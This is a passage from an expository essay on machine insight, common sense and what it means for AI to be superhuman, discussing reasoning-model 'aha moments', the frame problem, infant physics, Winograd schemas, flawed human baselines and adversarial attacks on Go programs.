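The networks were simple enough for the researchers to see why. Colour's effect on a network's answer depended on the product of two numbers, a weight *w* and a gate *g*. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01, and if both are 0.8, it is 0.64. Training pushes each number up in proportion to the other, so growth starts slowly and then accelerates. Löwe and colleagues also added random noise to each adjustment and a penalty that kept pulling the gate towards zero. The penalty kept the gate near zero until noise had made the weight large enough for training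 to push the gate up despite the penalty. Each number then made the other grow faster, and the network switched strategy.

A gradual process can therefore produce a delayed, sudden improvement in only some learners. This doesn't establish that the brain works the same way, and the task required learning over many trials, whereas a person can solve a matchstick puzzle in a single sitting. But suddenness alone is no longer a reason to think that the kind of learning that machines do can't produce insight.

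### The "aha moment" in language models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written output seemed to show insights. DeepSeek had trained it using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version of the model generated the words "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as an example of a model developing, through training, a strategy that nobody had taught it.

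*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that models already showed similar self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Base models learn from text in which people change their minds, so a model can write "wait" without having found a mistake. Reinforcement learning may then have made such phrases more common or more useful.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether changing course helps. They trained small language models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, collected over a million written solutions at different stages of training, and used another model to detect changes of strategy. Only about 6 per cent of solutions contained one. In their main model's mathematics, 14 per cent of solutions with a change of strategy were correct, against 33 per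 cent of the rest.

Hard problems could cause both changes of strategy and wrong answers, making the changes look more harmful than they are. Comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap in accuracy to about 8 percentage points. Across all three tasks, 2.6 per cent of solutions with a change were correct, against 16.4 per cent of those without, but most of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. On crosswords, solutions with a change were correct more often, 20 per cent against 10, though the difference could be due to chance when answers to the same clue are compared.

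The study gives good reason not to treat "wait" as evidence of insight in these small models, but it is weaker evidence about stronger ones. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did include DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but it solved only about half the mathematics problems in their test, whereas DeepSeek had reported 97.3 per cent on the same benchmark. They probably didn't test R1 under conditions in which it works well. As they acknowledge, their method also relies on what a model writes, so it would miss a change of representation that left no trace in the text.

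Telling a model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider unprompted. When the researchers had their main model answer each mathematics problem again, with an instruction to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32 to 41 per cent. About twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Solving insight problems without insight

A model might still solve the problems that people solve by insight. One test is Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four hidden groups, and some words seem to belong together but don't. In 2024 Samadarshi and colleagues found that the best model they tested completely solved only 18 per cent of the puzzles, and expert players did much better. By late 2025 the leading reasoning models scored above 90 per cent, with credit for partial solutions, on a version by Lech Mazur that adds extra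 misleading words.

A high score could partly reflect memory, because solutions to old puzzles are online. Researchers call this contamination. Metcalfe and Wiebe had the same problem with students, so they removed any puzzle that a student already knew. Nobody can reliably do this for a model whose training data are secret, so examiners need new puzzles. For this reason, Mazur reports scores on the hundred most recent puzzles separately. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a computer to generate 130 new crossword clues, and their smallest model solved 8 per cent of them before training on crosswords and 10 per cent after. That model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

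Another method is to alter a famous puzzle so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the water lilies spread by the same area each day instead of doubling, they would cover half the lake on day 30. A model that still answers 59 has probably recalled the original. A model that answers both versions correctly has not relied on the memorised answer, though it may have seen similar alterations. A problem that nobody has solved before, such as an open question in mathematics, has no published answer to memorise.

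A machine can find even a new solution without anything like human insight. The matchstick equation contains thirteen sticks, and a short program could try moving each one to every permitted place until the equation was true. It would find III = III = III almost immediately. People get stuck because they assume that the plus sign must stay, but the program would try moving its sticks like any others. For small puzzles like this, a machine may not need the insight that gets people out of an impasse.

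A large problem has too many possible moves to try them all, so a machine also needs a way to choose a useful representation. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn through training which moves are worth considering, at least in games with fixed rules. This may not extend to every problem people solve by insight, but researchers can test whether it does with new problems.

Whether a machine experiences insight is a separate question, and asking a language model would settle little, because it has been trained on countless descriptions of the feeling. It is easier to test whether a model solves insight problems the way people do. If it represented matchstick equations as people do, III = III + III should be much harder for it than VI = VII + I, even when both were new to it, and solving one puzzle of the harder kind should make the next one easy. A model that solved both equally well from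 the start would probably be using a different method.

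## What cognitive science knows about common sense

People notice insight because it is rare, but they use common sense so constantly that they tend to notice it only when someone else seems to lack it. The term covers at least three different things, and a person or a machine could have one without the others.

Common sense can mean knowledge of the everyday world. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, in The New Atlantis, lists facts about a coffee mug, such as that it will break if it falls from the window but not if it falls on the carpet, that it weighs less than Saturn, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. Nobody memorises such facts, and the list could go on forever. Common sense can also mean the ability to work out what matters in a situation. When wind blows through the window, the mug matters because it can hold down the papers on the desk. And when people call a claim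 "just common sense", they often mean that almost everyone believes it, which doesn't make it true.

### Why common sense was hard to program

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed to give a program common sense by writing down the facts it needed in formal logic and letting it deduce the rest. In his example, someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the car is at home, that people can walk around a home and that they can drive around a county. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

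Ten years later, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the frame problem. Suppose a robot is programmed with the facts that a mug is on the desk, the mug is blue and the lamp is on, and with the rule that an object moved to a place is then at that place. If the robot moves the mug to the shelf, it can deduce that the mug is on the shelf. It can't deduce that the mug is still blue or that the lamp is still on, because it has no rule that moving a mug doesn't change the mug's color or turn off the lamp. A programmer could add a rule for each pair of an action and a property it leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need up to 100,000 rules.

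The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise. Logicians took about twenty years to make this work properly. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs only one rule for each property. For the lamp, the rule is

$$\text{On}_{\text{after}}\iff \text{SwitchOn}\ \lor\ (\text{On}_{\text{before}}\land\neg\,\text{SwitchOff})$$

which means that the lamp is on after an action if the action switched it on, or if it was on already and the action didn't switch it off. Moving the mug doesn't switch the lamp off, so the lamp stays on. But if the robot's arm catches the cable and pulls out the plug, the rule gives the wrong answer. The rule works only if its author has thought of everything that can turn off a lamp.

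Reiter's method therefore solves the logical problem for a small, fully described world. Philosophers use "frame problem" for the broader question of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter without first checking the countless others.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gave several reasons in 2015 why the rules of common sense are hard to list. Nobody has worked out the rules for many parts of everyday life. Situations that seem simple can be logically complicated, and most everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain. Rare situations are also very numerous, and each might need its own rule. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) note that even the rule "if an object doesn't fit in a container, a larger object won't fit either" is certain only on some readings of "larger" and "fit".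 A fishing rod won't fit in a rucksack, for example, but a football that takes up more space will.

Some projects tried to collect common-sense facts. According to *Sentiment Analysis Using Common-Sense and Context Information*, ordinary people on the internet gave the ConceptNet database more than 250,000 relations, such as "a restaurant is used for eating." But a program that has these facts still needs a way to choose which ones to use.

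### What infants expect of objects

People don't learn common sense from a list. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with what she calls core knowledge, a few early-developing systems for reasoning about things like objects, people's actions, number and space.

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a 1992 study by Spelke and her colleagues, four-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball fall behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor. The researchers then put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. When the screen rose, the ball was sometimes on the shelf and sometimes on the floor underneath, as if it had passed through the shelf. The infants looked longer at the impossible result, although they had already seen the ball in that position many times.

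*Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* summarises findings that infants expect objects to persist, hold together and move along smooth paths, and that at around six months they have different expectations for solids and liquids. Researchers infer these expectations from longer looking, which is indirect evidence because an infant might look longer for reasons other than surprise. Even if Spelke is right about core knowledge, it explains only the beginnings of common sense, since an infant who expects a ball to stop at a shelf doesn't yet know that a wet teabag can stain a letter.

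### Simulating physics in the head

Adults can often tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that they do this by running a rough mental simulation, much as a video game does. A person doesn't see exactly where every object is, so the simulation runs several times from slightly different starting positions. If the stack falls in seven runs out of ten, the person judges that it has about a 70 per cent chance of falling.

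To test this, Battaglia and his colleagues showed people towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate whether each would fall. The simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation given the exact position of every block had a correlation of only 0.64. The difference comes partly from towers that are precariously balanced but stable. The exact simulation predicts that these towers will stand. When the simulation includes small errors in position, they fall, and people also tend to think they will fall, so the model accounts for some of people's mistakes as well as their successes.

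A close fit on block towers doesn't show that people use simulation everywhere. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) found that people make an error that this kind of simulation shouldn't produce. Sixty people watched short clips of a pink ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the two could collide. People rated how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass. At another point, they saw the same scene and rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the pink ball and that the pink ball would then end up on the grass.

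The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it happens, the ball ends up on the grass. Yet people gave the second outcome an average probability of 44.7 per cent, against 37.4 per cent for the ball ending up on the grass in any way. On average across the scenes, 72 per cent of people made this error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Someone who counted the results of simulations wouldn't make this error. If the cannonball knocks the ball onto the grass in four runs out of ten, the ball lands on the grass in at least four. Separate sets of runs for the two questions might differ by chance, but not consistently in the same direction. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found the effect again with 180 people, using other wordings to check that people hadn't misread the question, and with 100 people who saw different scenes. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction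 Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appears in some other physical tasks but not all. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* reports further experiments in which people often lost track of which object was which and put events in the wrong order.

Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. Someone who is asked only about the pink ball may leave the cannonball out of the simulation and so miss one of the ways the ball could reach the grass. If so, simulation could still be part of the explanation, and it would take much less mental work. But the theory must then explain how people decide what is relevant, which is the broader frame problem again. People may instead rely on general rules about how objects behave, as *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out, so researchers haven't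 settled the mechanism even for falling blocks.

### How far people agree

In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured common sense as shared belief. According to *Commonsensicality*, an account from their laboratory, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, 2,046 people each rated 50 claims from a collection of 4,407. For each claim, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

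The second question matters because people can't rely on a shared belief if they don't know that others share it. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 thought that most people would agree. The claim's score combines the two:

$$\sqrt{2\left|\tfrac{19}{22}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\times\tfrac{21}{22}}\approx 0.83$$

The absolute value measures how far opinion is from an even split. Doubling it gives 0 when half the people agree with a claim and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The other fraction is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view.

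Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Race and political leaning made little difference to what people considered common sense. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims, and found that most such groups were small or agreed on few claims. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* adds that people overestimated how far others shared their views on religion but judged agreement on technical topics almost perfectly.

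The finding about groups is less secure than the ratings because no one rated all the claims, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers. The choice of claims also matters, since nearly a third came from political campaign emails and books of aphorisms, where disagreement is expected. People share many beliefs that they almost never state, such as that a mug weighs less than Saturn, and a collection of things people say will tend to leave these out. The study is therefore better evidence against the idea that everyone shares one large stock of opinions than against the idea that everyone knows roughly how everyday objects behave.

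### The Winograd schemas

Most tests of common sense in AI assume that there is a right answer. The best-known one began with a pair of sentences that the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote in 1972. One reads, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other has "advocated" instead of "feared". With "feared", "they" means the councilmen, and with "advocated" it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader seems to need to know why councils refuse permits. In 2010 another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, proposed replacing the Turing test with pairs like this, which he called Winograd schemas. An examiner picks one sentence at random from each pair and asks what the pronoun refers to. Because the sentences differ by only a word or two, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one and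 wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average.

The test looked hard for several years. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on a set of related pronoun problems. One later program solved 84 per cent of a standard collection of schemas when a person translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences. This fits Davis and Marcus's view that knowledge was the difficult part. Using large language models, Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 per cent that November. People had scored 92 per cent on about half of the same sentences.

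The same team had built a larger and supposedly harder test, WinoGrande. They paid people online to write about 44,000 sentences, then used a program to remove those that a model could solve from patterns in the words. Their own model scored 79 per cent and a later one scored over 91 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the sentences were poor. In one, the reader has to decide whether a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths were square, though the sentence already describes the tablecloths as square.

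Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the original test, concluded that it had failed. It was easy for people and easy to mark, but passing it didn't show that a system had common sense. One reason was that some schemas had shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" repaired (the roof) or removed (the tree). In ordinary text, "repaired" appears with roofs more often than with trees, so a model can answer correctly without understanding the accident. But other researchers counted only 37 sentences like this among 273, too few to explain a score of 90 per cent.

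In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a more revealing test, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned Winograd sentences into nonsense that people wouldn't be expected to answer correctly. The model RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It must have been using clues that had nothing to do with the situation the sentence described. But it scored much higher on the real sentences, so these clues explain only part of its success.

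The test was also narrow. A person who knows that a trophy is too large for a suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a van or follow a film in which someone packs one. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a model trained to interpret pronouns may not be able to apply what it has learned to anything else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks that worked only for this task. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret these pronouns because people use it to do so, but a machine could reach the same answers by a different process.

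### Newer tests of language and video models

Common sense can be tested without assuming that every claim has a right answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions as people about 4,407 claims: whether they agreed with each claim, and whether they thought most people would. A model scored well if it agreed with the majority of people and correctly predicted what the majority thought. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. The study included GPT-5, but most of the other models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

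A low score may not reflect a defect in the model. Twelve of 21 people agreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus lost a point for disagreeing, as the other nine people did, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's score and how much users generally liked its answers.

Models show a different weakness on questions with clear answers. In early 2026, people shared a question about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Several leading models of the time recommended walking because the distance was short. They could have explained that a car wash needs a car, but they didn't apply this fact. The question is a poor test now that many people have discussed it online. The miscounted mugs in Google's benchmark,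 from November 2026, are better evidence that strong models still get easy questions wrong, though counting them tests vision and attention as well as common sense.

Researchers test video models much as Spelke tested infants. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues at Meta studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might cease to exist while hidden behind a screen. On one test the network made larger prediction errors for the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs. On two others it did so in only 62 and 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Even versions trained on a week of video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues argued that nobody has to build core knowledge into a machine, since training can supply some of it. This doesn't settle whether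 infants are born with it, because a network and a baby could acquire the same expectation in different ways.

A few months later, the same company released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex scenes. Most of the models tested performed at about chance, while people were almost always right. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the contrast with V-JEPA's 98 per cent shows, as the Winograd schemas did, that success on one set of simple cases may not carry over to the next.

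### What superhuman common sense could mean

If common sense is knowledge of the everyday world, a machine could have more of it than any person. No single person knows how to knit, stack hay, repair a boiler and behave at a wedding in every country. A language model trained on text from people who do these things has probably already learned more everyday facts than any one of them knows, although some of what it has learned will be wrong. Examiners can check many such facts by trying them out, and people who practise each craft can check others.

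A machine could also be better than people at working out what matters, because people often get this wrong. They forget that the shop will be closed, or that the sofa won't go round the bend in the stairs. If a machine's plans failed less often for reasons like these, it would have better common sense, and anyone could observe the difference. Physical predictions are even easier to score, since a tower either falls or doesn't. A machine could also avoid the conjunction fallacy, which most people in the cannonball experiment committed.

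If common sense is what most people believe, a machine can predict those beliefs better than other people can, but it makes little sense to say that it surpasses people. On the measure that Nguyen and colleagues used, a perfect score would go to someone who sided with the majority on every claim and always knew which side that was. That person would sometimes be mistaken, because the majority sometimes is. For example, many people believe that an object moving along a curve will keep curving once nothing guides it, an error that *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* discusses. In fact, the object moves in a straight line if no other force acts on it. If most people made this error, a machine that answered correctly would lose points for disagreeing with them, but it could still earn points for predicting their answer.

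## What it means to be superhuman at something

Whether a machine has better common sense than people depends on how one measures common sense, and the same is true of most abilities. To claim that a machine is superhuman, one has to specify the people it is compared with, the task, the conditions, and whether it is better only on average or even at its worst. Calling a program "superhuman at chess", for example, leaves open whether it beats club players or world champions, needs a minute or a week per move, and wins most of its games or all of them.

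### Which people, which tasks and which conditions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." This definition doesn't specify which humans the intellect must exceed. The mathematician I. J. Good had been more exact in 1965, when he described a machine that could far surpass "any man however clever".

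*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence). A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the next level requires the 99th. A "superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms 100 per cent of humans, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill. Otherwise, a program that knew fifty words of Welsh would rank above the 99th percentile, because nearly everyone in the world knows none.

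Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A machine that narrowly beat every person at three-quarters of these tasks and failed at the rest would therefore be superhuman on their scale, but not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scale that puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the 99th-percentile level, below the top one, although Yudkowsky and Soares call Deep Blue superhuman. Both programs beat a champion, but winning one match doesn't show that a program would beat everyone.

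Nobody can test everyone, and a sample is a poor guide to the very best. Suppose a machine outperforms every one of 1,000 adults chosen at random. The chance that this sample includes anyone from the top 1 in 10,000 is

$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.095$$

or less than 10 per cent. More than half a million adults around the world could still be better than the machine. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, propose reporting what percentage of a sample the system outperforms. They note that beating the sample's top scorer would be a stronger test, but that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is.

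Their sample would represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. That seems reasonable for everyday reasoning, but few of those adults can do research mathematics, so a machine that outperformed 99 per cent of them at it could still be far worse than most mathematicians. The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. Early reports put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-examination that put it at the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who passed.

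Test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. Suppose a machine answers 80 per cent of a set of questions in a minute and gains nothing from extra time, while experts answer 50 per cent in a minute and 90 per cent in a day. The machine is better than the experts when the limit is a minute and worse when it is a day. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. They would test a machine together with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it. They admit that this is like deciding a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. The comparison should also include cost, because a system that solves a problem once in a thousand expensive attempts may be no substitute for a person who solves it on the first.

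### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Someone could accept that machines surpass people at particular tasks and still doubt that superhuman *general* intelligence makes sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated this in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, when GPT-3 was a leading language model.

Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and that psychologists can summarise this pattern in a single number, called *g*. When the writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* couldn't extend beyond the highest human scores, he replied that it only measures differences among people and doesn't explain how thinking works. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating for a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating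 the rating. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can already fly and see X-rays, but they do so with unrelated technologies rather than a single "superpower".

Aaronson argued that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine passes this test, even though physics presumably rules it out. His example of superintelligence was a being as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He saw no reason to think such a being physically impossible. The width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, which didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory.

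Pinker objected that something we can imagine and recognise isn't necessarily a single real phenomenon. He added that each task is hard in its own way, citing driving, which had proved much harder to automate than he had expected. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about one device that played music, carried messages and did difficult calculations. Such a device would have been hard to build, as the sceptic said, but the idea of it was coherent.

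One kind of machine, the computer, can do very different things, but this doesn't show that intelligence will work the same way. Pinker may still be right that no single quantity underlies all intelligent behaviour, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require one. Similarly, an athlete who won all ten events of a decathlon would be the best in the field whether or not general athletic ability exists.

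In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why a single scale fails when no competitor is best at every task. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 50 at counting objects in pictures, while a person scores 40 and 95. The machine leads by 70 to 67.5 if the two tasks are weighted equally, but the person leads by about 77 to 63 if counting objects is given twice the weight. If the machine raised its counting score to 97, it would lead under any weighting.

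Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will get that far ahead in virtually every domain. Because machines are built so differently from people, they expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject. Current models fit this description, since they can help with research mathematics but also miscount mugs. A difference in design is a reason to expect different weaknesses, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine's weakest performance will stay below ours. Pocket calculators, for example, work nothing like people, yet they do every ordinary sum at least as easily as we do.

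They also object that judging general intelligence by human tasks is arbitrary, since humans would fail a test based on dolphin tasks, such as communicating by echolocation. This is a fair criticism of using humans as the standard for all intelligence, but it matters less when the question is whether machines can surpass human abilities, because that question already calls for a comparison with humans.

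There is some evidence that a model's score on one kind of test doesn't predict its score on another. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that researchers often treat as an intelligence test, and on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. The models that did better on the puzzles didn't necessarily do better with users. This may be partly because users reward style as well as ability. Instead of a single number, Burnell and colleagues report a profile across ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, so readers can see where a machine is ahead of people and where it is behind.

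### Faulty human baselines

To show that a machine outperforms people, researchers need to measure accurately how well people do. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) checked how researchers had measured human performance on popular tests of natural-language understanding (NLU). On one of these tests, SuperGLUE, the best programs had beaten the human score on six of the ten tasks.

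On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only some of the questions the machines answered. In the worst case, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions and machines answered 3,245. People scored 89.0 per cent and the best program scored 92.4. But a score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the program's lead could have been luck.

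Where the researchers had reported pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and people on low pay may not have tried hard. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the accompanying passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. In another task, people had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. When researchers put six of these items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen, 14 thought that "line" meant different things in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", but the official answer is that the meaning is the same.

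These faults didn't all favour the machines. On six of the tasks, the "human" score came from a majority vote of five workers, so programs were compared with a group rather than an individual. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the tests didn't establish whether language models were superhuman. Their criticisms concern programs from 2023 and earlier, but the same mistakes would spoil a comparison with any later model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how their test differed from the machine's.

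### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the official answers can do more than add noise. They can put competitors in the wrong order. Suppose a test has two possible answers to each question, and 90 per cent of the official answers, or labels, are correct. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 90 per cent. Now take a person who is right 95 per cent of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the labels. She agrees with a label when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

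$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.10=0.86$$

A third competitor has learned to reproduce the labels exactly, including their errors.

| Competitor | Score on the test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the labels' errors | 100% | 90% |
| Perfect model | 90% | 100% |
| Person | 86% | 95% |

The copying model appears superhuman even though it is less accurate than the person, and the perfect model appears worse than the copying model.

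A model can learn to copy errors if its training labels contain the same kinds of error as the test. Declerck and colleagues found a likely case in a SuperGLUE task about what follows from a conversation. One speaker says, "I don't think they should abolish it", and the label treats "they should abolish it" as false, though the remark shows only that the speaker doubts it. The labels followed this pattern often enough for a program to learn it, and a careful person who didn't follow it would lose points.

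*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) introduces a way to compare the accuracy of people and models without knowing the correct answers. The method calculates the highest accuracy that people could have and the lowest that the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the people's highest, the model is more accurate than the average person who labelled the data.

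The limit on human accuracy comes from how often people agree. If two people are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time, so they must agree at least that often. In reverse, if they agree only 81 per cent of the time, their average accuracy can't be much above 90 per cent. For *K* people, where $\ell_i$ is the label that person *i* gives, the limit is

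$$\text{average human accuracy}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

The sum also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit looser when there are few people. For three people who agree with one another 81 per cent of the time, the limit is about 93.5 per cent. The formula assumes that one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. This is plausible, because easy questions tend to be easy for everyone.

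Xu and colleagues score the model by how often it agrees with the combined human labels. Both this score and the model's true accuracy count the cases where the model and the labels are right. The score also counts cases where they share the same error, while true accuracy also counts cases where the model is right and the labels are wrong. So if the model corrects the labels' errors at least as often as it repeats them, its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. The perfect model and the person in the table both satisfy this condition, but the copying model doesn't, and the method would wrongly certify it.

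Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average person's accuracy could be at most 90.4 per cent, and the best model they considered agreed with the combined labels 91.9 per cent of the time. If the assumptions hold, the model was almost certainly better than the average person. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, another model was ahead by 97.1 per cent to 96.0, but the researchers were only 62 per cent confident in that result. When the reviews had five possible ratings, no model passed.

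Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers, and the assumptions held. But the models in that check had learned from computer-generated pictures, so they had no human errors to copy. The SNLI models had learned from human labels, so the assumption about shared errors is much less secure for them. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct answers to test it.

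### Go programs that people can beat

Go avoids all these problems with labels because the rules decide who wins. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they trick KataGo into serious blunders.

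The same trick worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never trained against. Human experts also learned it and could then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained further on games against an adversary to learn how to respond.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program would be "good at chess" if it could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. This has happened with Go programs, and an average win rate can hide such a weakness. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9 per cent of its games against ordinary opponents and 3 per cent against those who know a trick for beating it. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, KataGo still wins 99.8 per cent of its games overall, but if everyone learns it, that falls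 to 3 per cent. Dhar and colleagues similarly point out that two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system by its worst result across a set of tests in each family of abilities. KataGo would score very badly if one of those tests included the adversaries. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people are susceptible to optical illusions, and we don't treat that as evidence that we lack general intelligence. Nobody has been able to train an opponent on endless games against a copy of a Go champion, so we don't know what weaknesses a similar search would find in human players. A champion who kept losing to the same trick would probably work out what was happening, though, whereas KataGo doesn't learn between games unless someone retrains it.

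KataGo is therefore superhuman at ordinary Go, but some people can still beat it. A professional who uses it to analyse normal games can rely on its average strength. Anyone betting on it against any opponent would need to know about its worst games, because opponents could choose to play in ways it handles badly.

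## What behaviour can and cannot show about ability

KataGo won almost all its ordinary games, and those wins did not reveal that an odd style of play would beat it. The same problem arises whenever examiners judge a system by its behaviour, because they see its responses to a limited number of inputs and have to infer how it would respond to others. A system can succeed without the ability the examiners had in mind, or fail despite having it.

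### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word "think". He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the human. Both try to convince the judge that they are. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

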